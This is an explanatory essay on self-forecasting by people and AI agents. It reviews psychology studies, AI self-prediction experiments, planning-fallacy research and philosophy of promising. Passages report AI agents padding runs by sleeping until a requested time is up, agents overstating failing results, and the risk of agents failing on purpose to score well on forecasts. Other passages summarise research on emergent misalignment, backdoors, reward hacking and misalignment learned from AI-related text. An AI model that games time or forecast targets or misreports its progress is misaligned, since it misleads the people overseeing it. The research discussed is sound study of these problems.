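*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomized trials with over 100,000 participants and found an effect of only 0.06. In six of the trials, researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the analyses that show an effect. Those six had an average effect of −0.02, compared with 0.09 in the other 37.

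Many of the trials in this review asked about attitudes or past behavior, so the review doesn't test self-forecasts alone. The large voting experiments come closer to doing so, and they also found little or no effect. For most adults in ordinary circumstances, asking for a prediction probably changes behavior by a few percentage points at most. In a commentary, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) also judged the case for using the effect in public health to be limited.

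### Why asking might matter

One proposed explanation is that people want to act consistently with what they think they should do. Someone who predicts that they will give blood may notice that they seldom do, even though they think they should. Psychologists call the resulting discomfort cognitive dissonance, and giving blood would relieve it. This could explain why the effect is larger for socially desirable acts. But when Wood and colleagues rated how uncomfortable a broken prediction would make people in each study, the studies with higher ratings didn't show larger effects.

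Another explanation is that predicting an act makes it easier to recall later. Sherman thought that people who make a prediction imagine themselves performing the act and link it with reasons for doing so. Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues add that people may later remember the prediction itself and use it as a guide. However, some studies have found effects up to a year after the question, when any temporary boost to memory should have faded. Wood and colleagues also found smaller effects where the question should have made the act easier to picture, although this explanation implies larger ones.

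The question may also lead people to form an intention. Like the guest at Liu and Price's bed and breakfast, someone who has never thought about volunteering may answer "Would you?" by deciding. If so, that decision produces both the forecast and the act, and the forecast doesn't cause the act. This would explain why, according to Spangenberg and Greenwald, the effect appears mainly where people lack the experience to predict themselves confidently. Someone who has turned down the same charity every year has already decided, so the question doesn't prompt a new decision.

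If forming an intention were the whole explanation, though, asking "Do you intend to?" should work at least as well as asking "Will you?". In the review by Wood and colleagues, the average effect was 0.12 for intention questions and 0.29 for prediction questions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their tests of the other mechanisms were indirect too, because they had to estimate people's discomfort and attitudes from descriptions of each study. None of the three explanations has strong support.

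### Forecasts that stay in the conversation

If a language model states a forecast of its behavior and then acts in the same conversation, the forecast is part of the text from which it produces its next words. The forecast can therefore affect what the model does even if the model feels no discomfort and has no long memory.

Studies of forecasting accuracy usually exclude this effect by using separate conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar explicitly assume that asking a model about its behavior does not influence that behavior. Separating the forecast from the task makes accuracy easier to measure, but the results may not apply to an AI agent that announces what it will do and then does it in the same conversation. Such an agent may be more accurate because it follows its own announcement. Experimenters could test this by assigning the agent's forecasts, which Sherman couldn't do with his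 students.

### Training a model on its own record

When a model learns a forecast in training, separate conversations no longer help, because training changes the weights that produce both its forecasts and its behavior. Blandfort and Pawar ran into this problem when they tried to teach four models about their own habits.

Blandfort and Pawar used yes/no questions about behavior in 151 categories. In each category, "yes" affirms the behavior in some questions and "no" affirms it in others. A model that tends to say yes will affirm the behavior more often in the first kind of question, and the difference between the two rates is its acquiescence gap. They chose this measure because it varies much more from model to model than the overall rates do.

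Each training example showed a model several similar questions and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct reply was the model's own measured rate, such as 83. The test then used 40 categories left out of training.

They describe the procedure as

G(M) = finetune(M₀, behavior(M)).

Here M₀ is the original model, behavior(M) is a record of how a model M behaves, and G(M) is the model produced by training M₀ to describe that record. The first round produces M₁ = G(M₀), which learns to describe M₀. But if the training also changes how M₁ behaves, that description is already out of date for M₁. Researchers could then measure M₁'s behavior and train a fresh copy of M₀ on the new record to get M₂ = G(M₁), and so on.

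A fixed point is a model M* for which G(M*) = M*. Training the original model to describe M* would produce M* itself, so the record used in training would still be true of the trained model. Blandfort and Pawar report one round, which doesn't show whether repeated rounds would reach a fixed point. As with other repeated updates, that depends on how much behavior changes with each change in the description.

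Behavioral drift is the change in behavior that the training causes. The table shows how much each model's acquiescence gap changed and how well the model's forecasts correlated with its measured behavior.

| Model | Drift | Before training: forecasts and own behavior | After training: forecasts and new behavior | After training: forecasts and old behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | +0.463 | +0.934 | +0.736 |
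| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | +0.761 | +0.949 | +0.942 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | +0.762 | +0.851 | +0.949 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | +0.719 | +0.713 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves. Llama also changed the most, with its gap moving by about 27 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama's forecasts now partly describe how it used to behave, and warn that comparing a model's forecasts with its old behavior overstates its self-knowledge.

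The correlations support this for Qwen but not for Llama. Qwen's forecasts matched its old behavior better than its new behavior, while Llama's matched its new behavior better. Perhaps learning to describe itself a certain way also made Llama act more like the description, though nobody has tested this. Some forecasts that were wrong about Llama's old behavior would then have come true of its new behavior, as in Sherman's experiments.

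Llama's forecasts could still be out of date, because a correlation is unaffected by the overall level. If training raised all of a model's gaps by 27 points and the model still forecast the old gaps, the correlation would be perfect but every forecast would be 27 points too low.

Low drift doesn't guarantee good forecasts either, because a model whose behavior stays the same still has to learn what that behavior is. Gemma barely changed and came close to a fixed point in one round, with correlations near +0.95. DeepSeek changed even less, but its forecasts reached a correlation of only about +0.72, though this was a large improvement from −0.17.

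Drift can also make a model easier to predict. After training, the correlation between Gemma's descriptions of how it treats different demographic groups and its actual behavior rose by 0.41. But other models' average behavior also predicted Gemma's better, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like them. When Blandfort and Pawar instead trained Llama to predict single responses, its improvement on the same test came entirely from becoming more like other models. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a forecaster can raise its score by making events more predictable, and something similar happened here without any reward for it.

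### From behavior to description and back

Training a model on a behavior can also teach it to describe that behavior. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned some models on examples of risky or cautious economic choices, and trained others to get the user to say a certain word. The examples never described the behavior, but the models could describe it afterwards without seeing any examples in the prompt. Some could also recognize that they had acquired a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off.

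The tasks differed, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the generic self-descriptions that Blandfort and Pawar found. Betley and colleagues instilled a specific tendency and asked about it, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how existing tendencies vary from one situation to another. A model could correctly describe itself as risk-seeking without being able to predict whether it takes more risks with money than with health.

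Self-descriptions can in turn change behavior. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or unpopular tastes in art. Misaligned models act against what their developers or users want. Training GPT-4.1 on the unpopular tastes raised its average misalignment score from 0.03 to 0.49.

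Tagade and colleagues then trained models on what such misaligned models wrote about themselves, which produced at least as much misalignment as the original examples had. Mixing ordinary self-descriptions into the harmful training data reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary instructions did.

These two experiments used only one model, GPT-4.1, and one harmful dataset. A misaligned model's account of itself may also convey its tone and attitudes, and a model that learns from this account may change because of those rather than the claims about behavior.

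### Training on other people's expectations

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about AI, much of it about systems that deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave and then behave that way, a problem called self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on different text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most writing about AI removed. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

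The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option, about situations such as designing a successor or avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

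| Training text | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI clearly affected the answers, but the extra documents about bad behavior had only a small effect, and none on questions they didn't cover. Removing ordinary writing about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points, which is better evidence that such writing does harm. The documents about good behavior had by far the largest effect.

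These first results show less about behavior than they seem to, because the models had not yet had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When prompted to choose an option as an AI assistant, such a model predicts what an AI assistant would choose. Tice and colleagues describe the questions as measuring this prediction. The forecast and the act are therefore the same thing in this test, and a model trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AI unsurprisingly predicts that an AI will behave well.

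All four models then received the same assistant training, on conversations and on pairs of better and worse replies. With a system prompt asking for good behavior, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. But the model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so reading about misaligned AI didn't simply make the finished model misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later.

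Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and explains why it won't take it, so the model's behavior may have changed through learning those reasons rather than through learning an expectation about how AI systems behave. A stricter test of self-fulfilling forecasts would use documents that describe how AI systems will behave without giving arguments or examples to imitate.

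Adding the documents only in the last 1% of initial training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after assistant training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. Average scores on general ability tests fell by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and they measured misalignment by having models choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over a long task.

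Training on documents about well-behaved AI also failed to prevent the broad misalignment that can follow from narrow bad examples. More specific documents have worked better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Anthropic researchers that models could become broadly misaligned after learning to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored. Training on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behavior eliminated the broader misalignment. Those documents changed what reward hacking implied about an AI that does it, so a model could learn to reward hack without also learning to behave badly elsewhere.

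## Planning on unreliable self-forecasts

Someone who agrees to deliver a report by Friday is relying on at least three self-forecasts: that the work will fit into the week, that they are able to do it, and that on Wednesday evening they will write instead of watching a film. Any of these can be wrong, even if making the forecast doesn't affect what they do. Psychologists and AI researchers have measured how far off the first two usually are. Work on the third comes mostly from economists and philosophers, who ask how an agent should plan if it can't rely on its future self to carry out the plan.

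### How long the work will take

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes a study in which students estimated when they would finish their senior theses. According to ideas42's *The Planning Fallacy*, their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Only 48.7% finished within their own worst-case estimates.

*Backward planning* defines the planning fallacy as underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer in the past. Buehler and colleagues found that people make this mistake about their own tasks but not about other people's, so a roommate may predict when a student will finish a thesis better than the student can, despite knowing less about it. When people forecast their own work, they think through the plan step by step and pay little attention to how earlier plans turned out.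 They also explain earlier delays in ways that make them seem irrelevant to the present task.

The usual remedy is to forecast as an outside observer would, which psychologists call taking the outside view. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a method proposed by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in which the planner collects similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and compares the new project with them. Suppose a consultant's last ten reports took 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2 and 3.0 times as long as she had predicted. She predicts that her next report will take 10 days. Half of the earlier reports took more than 1.5 times as long as predicted, so allowing 15 days gives her roughly an even chance of finishing on time. Eight of the ten took at most 1.9 times as long, so allowing 19 days gives her roughly an 80% chance.

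This corrects her average error, but it doesn't show which reports will be late. It also depends on comparing the new report with similar past ones. If the new report is for a difficult client, her record with easy clients will still make her too optimistic.

Language models tend to overestimate how long they will take to complete a task. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three AI agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them in separate runs with no deadline. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median run took 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On individual tasks, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

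Older models did worse on short tasks. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) reports that GPT-5's forecasts were typically six times too long. When the harder-looking task in a pair was the quicker one, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only 2 of 11 cases. Garikaparthi attributes this to missing information. Models have read a lot about how long tasks take people, but they can't observe their own speed, which depends partly on their hardware.

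An agent can also make a forecast of its running time come true by stretching the work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested something close to this by telling agents how long to work. When they asked for 16 times as much time on the same task, Fable worked 1.9 times as long and Astra 12.1 times as long. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs. The researchers read 49 of these runs and found Astra still making progress near the end in only 11. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and was sleeping until the time was up. Rewarding agents for accurate time estimates may therefore make them more likely to sleep until the estimated time is up.

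### Whether it will succeed

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could often predict which questions they would answer correctly. The outcome of an agent's task is harder to forecast because the task may take dozens of steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result.

In three studies from 2026, a model made a forecast before any work began. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 difficult changes to existing software, and took the forecast from a second copy of the model that could read the code but not run or change it. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, in *Blind Spots*, used tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, and ran each task 32 times. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, used unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics.

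| Model | Tasks | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software changes | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software changes | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software changes | 99% | 22% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal tasks | about 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal tasks | about 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal tasks | about 80% | 42% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

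All three models in the study by Suvarna and colleagues were overconfident. On a harder set of terminal tasks, they lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell further, so the gap between the two grew by two or three points.

Some forecasts seem to reflect the task more than the agent. On one terminal task, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Their forecasts did differ on another task, where Qwen forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times.

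An overconfident forecaster can still be useful if it gives higher forecasts to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail. The AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a forecaster that can't tell successes from failures and 1 for one that always ranks successes higher. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.62 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.64. Gemini, which was nearly certain of success every time, scored 0.53.

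### Nine conjectures out of 87

The mathematics study shows that a forecaster can rank its chances well and still be far too confident. Khaitan and colleagues asked the model to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, and to give a probability for each. Copies of the model then worked on them for almost three weeks. 87 problems remained after excluding those that were already solved or had faulty statements. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled 9.

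The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% every time. A forecast of 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09. But the model's forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician who could run the model on only 17 problems would have done well to pick the ones with the highest forecasts, but should not have expected it to solve most of them.

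Some of the overconfidence may come from the way the model selected the problems. Suppose an agent guesses its chances on many problems, and its guesses are too high as often as they are too low. If it then keeps only the problems that look promising, it will keep more of those where its guess was too high. It will succeed less often than it expects, even though its guesses had no bias before the selection. (A calibrated forecaster wouldn't have this problem.)

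This can't be the whole explanation, because the models were also overconfident on the software and terminal tasks, which researchers chose. But it matters for planning because agents often choose their own tasks. For example, a freelancer who accepts only jobs that look easy will find many of them harder than they looked.

### Deciding which tasks to take

Barkan and colleagues tested what overconfidence does to such choices. They offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A correct program earned a dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar, so an agent with probability p of success gains

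p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

dollars on average by accepting. It should accept if p is above 50%. An agent that forecasts 70% when its true chance is 40% expects to gain 40 cents and instead loses 20.

The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those the model could complete would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Each model received the result of each contract it accepted before the next offer.

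GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 both remained overconfident. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It could already tell better than chance which programs it could write, so once it became choosier, it mostly declined contracts it would have failed, even though its ability to tell them apart hadn't improved.

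Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions made sense given their own forecasts. Each model accepted contracts fairly consistently above some cutoff and declined them below it, as an agent maximizing its expected benefit would. The bad decisions came from the inflated forecasts. A model whose forecasts run about 30 points too high might therefore do better if it accepted only contracts that it gives at least an 80% chance of success. This wouldn't help Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts hardly distinguish one software task from another. For that model, the manager would do better to ignore the forecasts and use the 22% success rate.

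### Forecasts made along the way

An agent's forecasts often don't improve once it has started a task, even though it has more information than before. In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models repaired software and gave a new forecast after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Most of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at telling successes from failures.

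Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell instead. A second copy of Opus 4.5 read the unfinished work and put the chance of success at 58% on average after a quarter of the steps, 37% halfway and 17% after three-quarters. But its estimates fell about as much for attempts that would succeed as for those that would fail. An agent that gave up whenever this forecast fell below some level would abandon good attempts almost as readily as bad ones. The two studies' results may differ because an agent judging its own progress differs from a copy reading its work, though the studies also used different tasks and mostly different models.

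Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, suggest that forecasts in the middle of a task are so poor because agents often drop one line of search and start another before they finish. They followed five models through long web searches and difficult exam questions. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of only about 0.60 halfway through, but 0.85 at the end. On the hardest search questions, agents switched lines of search at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 switches per run.

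In one run, an agent looked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches. The fourth search, which combined two of the clues, led it to the man, and it finished at 95%. The early forecasts were reasonable for the searches it was then running, but it was about to abandon those. To forecast its success, it would have had to predict how it would change its approach. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening partway.

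Misplaced confidence can also stop an agent from changing its approach when it should. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an AI agent running a machine-learning experiment that repeatedly predicted its results would soon improve. At one point it described its program as "in strong state" when the program's average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method it was trying to beat. Agents in this situation blamed the settings or the length of training, and spent their time adjusting a method that didn't work.

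Asking a model to look for faults in finished work, instead of just asking for a verdict, can reduce its overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues told the copy of the model reviewing the work to look for bugs, its overconfidence fell by 13 to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad work, so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked just as well. Gemini and Opus lowered theirs more for bad work, which suggests that looking for bugs helped them tell bad work from good, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

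### What an agent knows about its own chances

An agent might have privileged access to its chances of success, for instance by sensing whether it remembers a fact. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found that a model's internal states during a task predict its success better than features of its visible output. This doesn't establish privileged access, since another model's internal states might predict the first model's success equally well.

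Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made that comparison for single questions. They gave the same questions to several models and recorded each model's internal state after it read them. They then trained simple classifiers to predict from those states whether one particular model would answer correctly. Overall, that model's own states had no clear advantage over the other models' states. But the models were right or wrong together on roughly 80% of factual questions, so a classifier could do well just by detecting which questions were hard for all the models.

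On the factual questions where two models differed, a model's own states predicted its performance about 5% better than the other model's states did, but they had no such advantage in mathematics. This makes sense if the private information is about memory. Another model's states can indicate how hard a calculation is, but not whether this model remembers who won a certain chess tournament. The models were fairly small, and the study tested what classifiers can extract from their states, not what the models can report.

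Models seem to make only weak use of any private information they have. In Ackerman's teammate game, a model could answer each question or pass it to its teammate, and the goal was for the team to get as many right as possible. He compared the model's choices with whether it had answered the same questions correctly before, adjusting for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The correlation never exceeded 0.3, though newer models did better. Some models tended not to pass questions even to a teammate that had been right every time.

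Training can make self-forecasts more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model that acts in simulated households, rewarding it for completing tasks and for accurate forecasts. The average gap between forecast and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the trained agent could recognize many of the tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. So it had mainly learned which tasks are hard for it, which an observer with the same records could also learn.

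Rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts of its own success has an obvious danger, because it can get a perfect score by forecasting failure and then failing on purpose. The reward for success guards against this. Leaving out some smaller terms, the agent in this study receives 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing, plus 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its forecast and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If its chance of success is p when it tries, and it honestly forecasts p, its average reward is

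p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p².

Under the full reward, failing on purpose earns exactly 1, and trying earns at least that much on average. With the forecasting reward alone, trying would earn an average of 1 − p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so any agent uncertain of success would do better to fail on purpose. Hathidara found that the training did not reduce the agent's success rate.

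### Putting off a chore

A forecast can also fail because the agent misjudges what it will want to do. Brunnermeier et al. (2008), in *The Planning Fallacy*, point out that people who miss deadlines have often left most of the work until the end. A student may know that a paper needs 40 hours and still hand it in late because they wrongly expected to start this week.

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin analyzed this in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). Their agents have a present bias, meaning that they give extra weight to whatever happens now. With a present bias of 1/2, an agent counts this week's costs and pleasures in full and everything later at half:

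U = u(now) + ½ × (the sum of all later u).

Each week, the agent sees all later weeks as equally distant, but when one of them arrives, the agent gives its downsides full weight. So the agent's preferences change as time passes, even if it learns nothing new.

Suppose the agent must spend one of the next four Saturdays writing a report and will miss that week's film. The films get better each week, and their values to the agent are 3, 5, 8 and 13. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whichever week the agent writes it. Without present bias, the agent would write it in week 1.

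A naive agent expects its future self to follow today's plan. A sophisticated agent knows that it will have the same bias every week. For each agent, the table compares the effort of writing now with how much effort waiting seems to take, which is half the effort of writing in the week when the agent expects to write.

| Week | Writing now | Waiting, to the naive agent | Waiting, to the sophisticated agent |
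|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (expects week 2) | 2.5 (expects week 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (expects week 3) | 6.5 (expects week 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (expects week 4) | 6.5 (expects week 4) |
| 4 | 13 | must write | must write |

The naive agent waits in week 1 because 2.5 is less than 3, in week 2 because 4 is less than 5, and in week 3 because 6.5 is less than 8. It therefore writes in week 4 and misses the best film.

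The sophisticated agent reasons backward from the deadline. In week 3 it would wait, because it would weigh waiting at 6.5 and writing at 8. So if it hasn't written the report by the end of week 2, it will write it in week 4. In week 2 it would weigh that delay at 6.5 and writing immediately at 5, so it will write then. Knowing this in week 1, it compares 3 for writing now with 2.5 for waiting until week 2, and waits. It writes the report in week 2, at a cost of 5 instead of 13.

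In week 1, both agents forecast that they will write the report in week 2, but only the sophisticated agent is right. The naive agent thinks that if it skipped week 2, it would write the report in week 3, so another delay seems minor. The sophisticated agent knows it would put the report off until week 4, so it writes the report in week 2.

A naive agent can do badly even without a strong bias. If later weeks counted at 61% instead of half, waiting in week 1 would seem to cost 3.05, more than the 3 for writing immediately, so both agents would write then. At 59%, waiting would seem to cost 2.95, so the naive agent would wait, and for similar reasons it would keep waiting until week 4. This two-point change would raise the naive agent's cost from 3 to 13, but the sophisticated agent's only from 3 to 5.

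### Spending a treat too soon

Now suppose the agent has a ticket for just one of the four films, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to it. Without present bias, it would wait for the last one. This table shows what waiting seems to be worth.

| Week | Film now | Waiting, to the naive agent | Waiting, to the sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (expects week 4) | 2.5 (expects week 2) |
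| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (expects week 4) | 4 (expects week 3) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (expects week 4) | 6.5 (expects week 4) |
| 4 | 13 | must go | must go |

The naive agent keeps planning to see the last film, but gives in during week 3 and gets 8. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would give in during week 3, which makes waiting in week 2 worth only 4, so it would go in week 2 instead. That makes waiting in week 1 worth only 2.5, so it goes to the worst film in week 1 and gets 3.

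Accurate self-prediction leaves the agent 8 better off with the report and 5 worse off with the ticket. In both cases it makes the agent act sooner, because an agent that expects to behave badly later has less reason to wait. Acting sooner helps when the danger is procrastination but hurts when it is impatience. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in their model a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences.

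The naive agent with the ticket does better because of a false belief, but it can't adopt that belief as a strategy. After a few months of giving in during the third week, it could take the outside view of its own record and would become a sophisticated agent. It would then start wasting its tickets on bad films unless it could bind itself in advance.

### Professor Procrastinate

An agent that correctly predicts its own bad behavior still has to decide what to do about it. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, which he is able to do. But he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which would be the worst outcome.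 If he declines, the editor will find someone slightly less qualified who will write it. Jackson and Pargetter ask whether he should accept.

To make this concrete, let accepting and writing be worth 10, declining 6, and accepting without writing 0.

According to actualism, which Jackson and Pargetter defend, he should compare what would actually happen if he accepted with what would happen if he declined. Accepting would lead to an outcome with a value of 0 and declining to one with a value of 6, so he should decline. According to possibilism, he should do his part in the best course open to him. That course is to accept and write, so he should accept.

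The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily. The professor's laziness frees him from a duty that a more conscientious colleague would have. In a more extreme case, a man will freely choose to poison two people tomorrow unless he poisons one today. If those are the only ways things would turn out, actualism seems to imply that he should poison one, even though he could poison nobody.

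The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to a disaster the agent foresees. If the professor accepts because he could write the review, the book's author gets no review. Accepting is part of the best course of action, but it does little good unless he also writes the review.

Jackson and Pargetter answer the first objection by saying that the professor still ought to accept and write, because that is the best complete course of action, and he is open to criticism for not taking it. They deny only that he therefore ought to accept. Someone who ought to do two things together normally ought to do each of them, but here accepting is valuable only if he also writes, and he won't. On the narrow question of how to answer the editor, actualism seems right, as long as the forecast is accurate and nothing the professor can do now would change whether he writes. The poisoner is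 a harder case for actualists, because even if they say he ought to poison nobody, their view still implies that he ought to poison one person.

The case is also awkward for Hieronymi's account, in which a person settles whether they will do something by deciding whether to do it. The professor can sincerely decide today to write the review and still have good evidence that he won't. Writing it depends on further decisions next week and the week after, which today's decision doesn't settle.

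A real professor is less certain about what he will do. If the chance that he would write the review is p, accepting is worth 10p on average, so he should accept only if p is above 60%. If he puts the chance at 80% when it is really 30%, he expects accepting to be worth 8, but it is worth only 3, half the 6 he would get by declining. The overconfident models made the same mistake with their contracts, except that they misjudged their ability rather than their future motives.

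Douglas Portmore has defended a view between the two, called securitism. On this view, what the professor should do depends on which courses of action he can secure now by forming an intention that would last. If a firm decision today would get the review written, he should make that decision and accept. If he would drop it by next week however firmly he decided, he can't yet secure both accepting and writing, so he should decline. What happened to the last few reviews he agreed to write is better evidence of which case he is in than his confidence today that this time will be different.

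## Making commitments without being able to predict oneself

Professor Procrastinate can avoid causing trouble by declining the review, but other commitments are harder to turn down. Smokers promise their families they will quit, and couples promise to stay together for life, though they know how often people break such promises. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, quotes a medical journal's estimate that most ex-smokers tried to quit several times, often as many as 8 to 10, before they succeeded.

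A promise normally conveys that the person will do what they promise. Marušić points out that "I promise to quit" makes the same promise as "I will quit, I promise", which includes the assertion "I will quit". He infers that a promise is sincere only if the person making it believes they will keep it. But a smoker with no special reason to expect success has good evidence that they will fail. Such a smoker seems to have three options: believe they will quit despite the evidence, promise insincerely, or not promise at all.

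### Promising against the evidence

Marušić thinks the smoker may believe, against the evidence, that they will quit, because quitting is up to them. On his account, something is up to a person if they could fail to do it only by ceasing to try. Getting into Yale Law School isn't up to an applicant, who may try their hardest and still be rejected. But a smoker who never stops trying to quit won't go back to smoking. (Marušić sets aside outside events, such as a spouse leaving.) When something is up to us, he argues, we should settle whether we will do it by asking whether we have good enough reasons to. If the smoker has such reasons, they can promise to quit and believe that they will. The smoker's doctor can't reason this way, because the doctor doesn't control what the smoker does and can rely only on the statistics. In *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), Marušić concludes that such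 promises need not be irresponsible.

Marušić's view doesn't permit wishful thinking in general, though the obvious objection is that it does, since the smoker seems to believe in success because success would be good. The view doesn't let anyone believe in God for practical reasons, because nobody can make it true that God exists, and it doesn't let the smoker ignore the evidence. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler imagine someone who would have an 80% chance of running a marathon after getting a place. They think the runner should consider whether the race is worth so much effort, and how best to prepare. They also accept that the 20% risk prevents the runner from knowing that they will run. But they reject treating the 80% as the answer to "Will I run?".

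This answers only part of the objection. As with Vavova's runner, being in control doesn't improve the odds, and the odds still matter when deciding whether to pay for an expensive training group.

In *Promising to Try* (2015), D'Cruz and Kalef argue that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure typically promise only to try. Marušić had already objected that if something is up to us, promising to keep trying amounts to promising to do it, and promising anything less has little substance. In *What's wrong with promising to try?* (2017), he adds that saying "I'll try" presents a choice as if it depended on circumstances beyond our control. That seems right about a groom who promises to try to be faithful. But when the other person will make plans that depend on success, saying "I'll try" at least warns them to have a backup.

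### Using a forecast without hiding behind it

White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, defends a middle position. He imagines someone who would like to phone their mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel on the call. It would be best to call and be kind, but White thinks it may be right to send an email instead. Marušić would say that predicting the cruelty treats it as outside the caller's control. White replies that the caller admits only that a decision made now won't settle what they say later, and that they can still accept that they will be to blame for it.

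White doesn't think every such forecast is a good excuse, though. Pierre knows a friend's embarrassing secret and is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that he will tell it eventually, so he may as well tell it now, when it will get a laugh. To separate the two cases, White compares three courses of action:

- A, the best course (calling and being kind, or keeping the secret);
- B, the fallback (sending an email, or telling the secret now);
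- C, attempting A and failing (calling and being cruel, or telling the secret later for no benefit).

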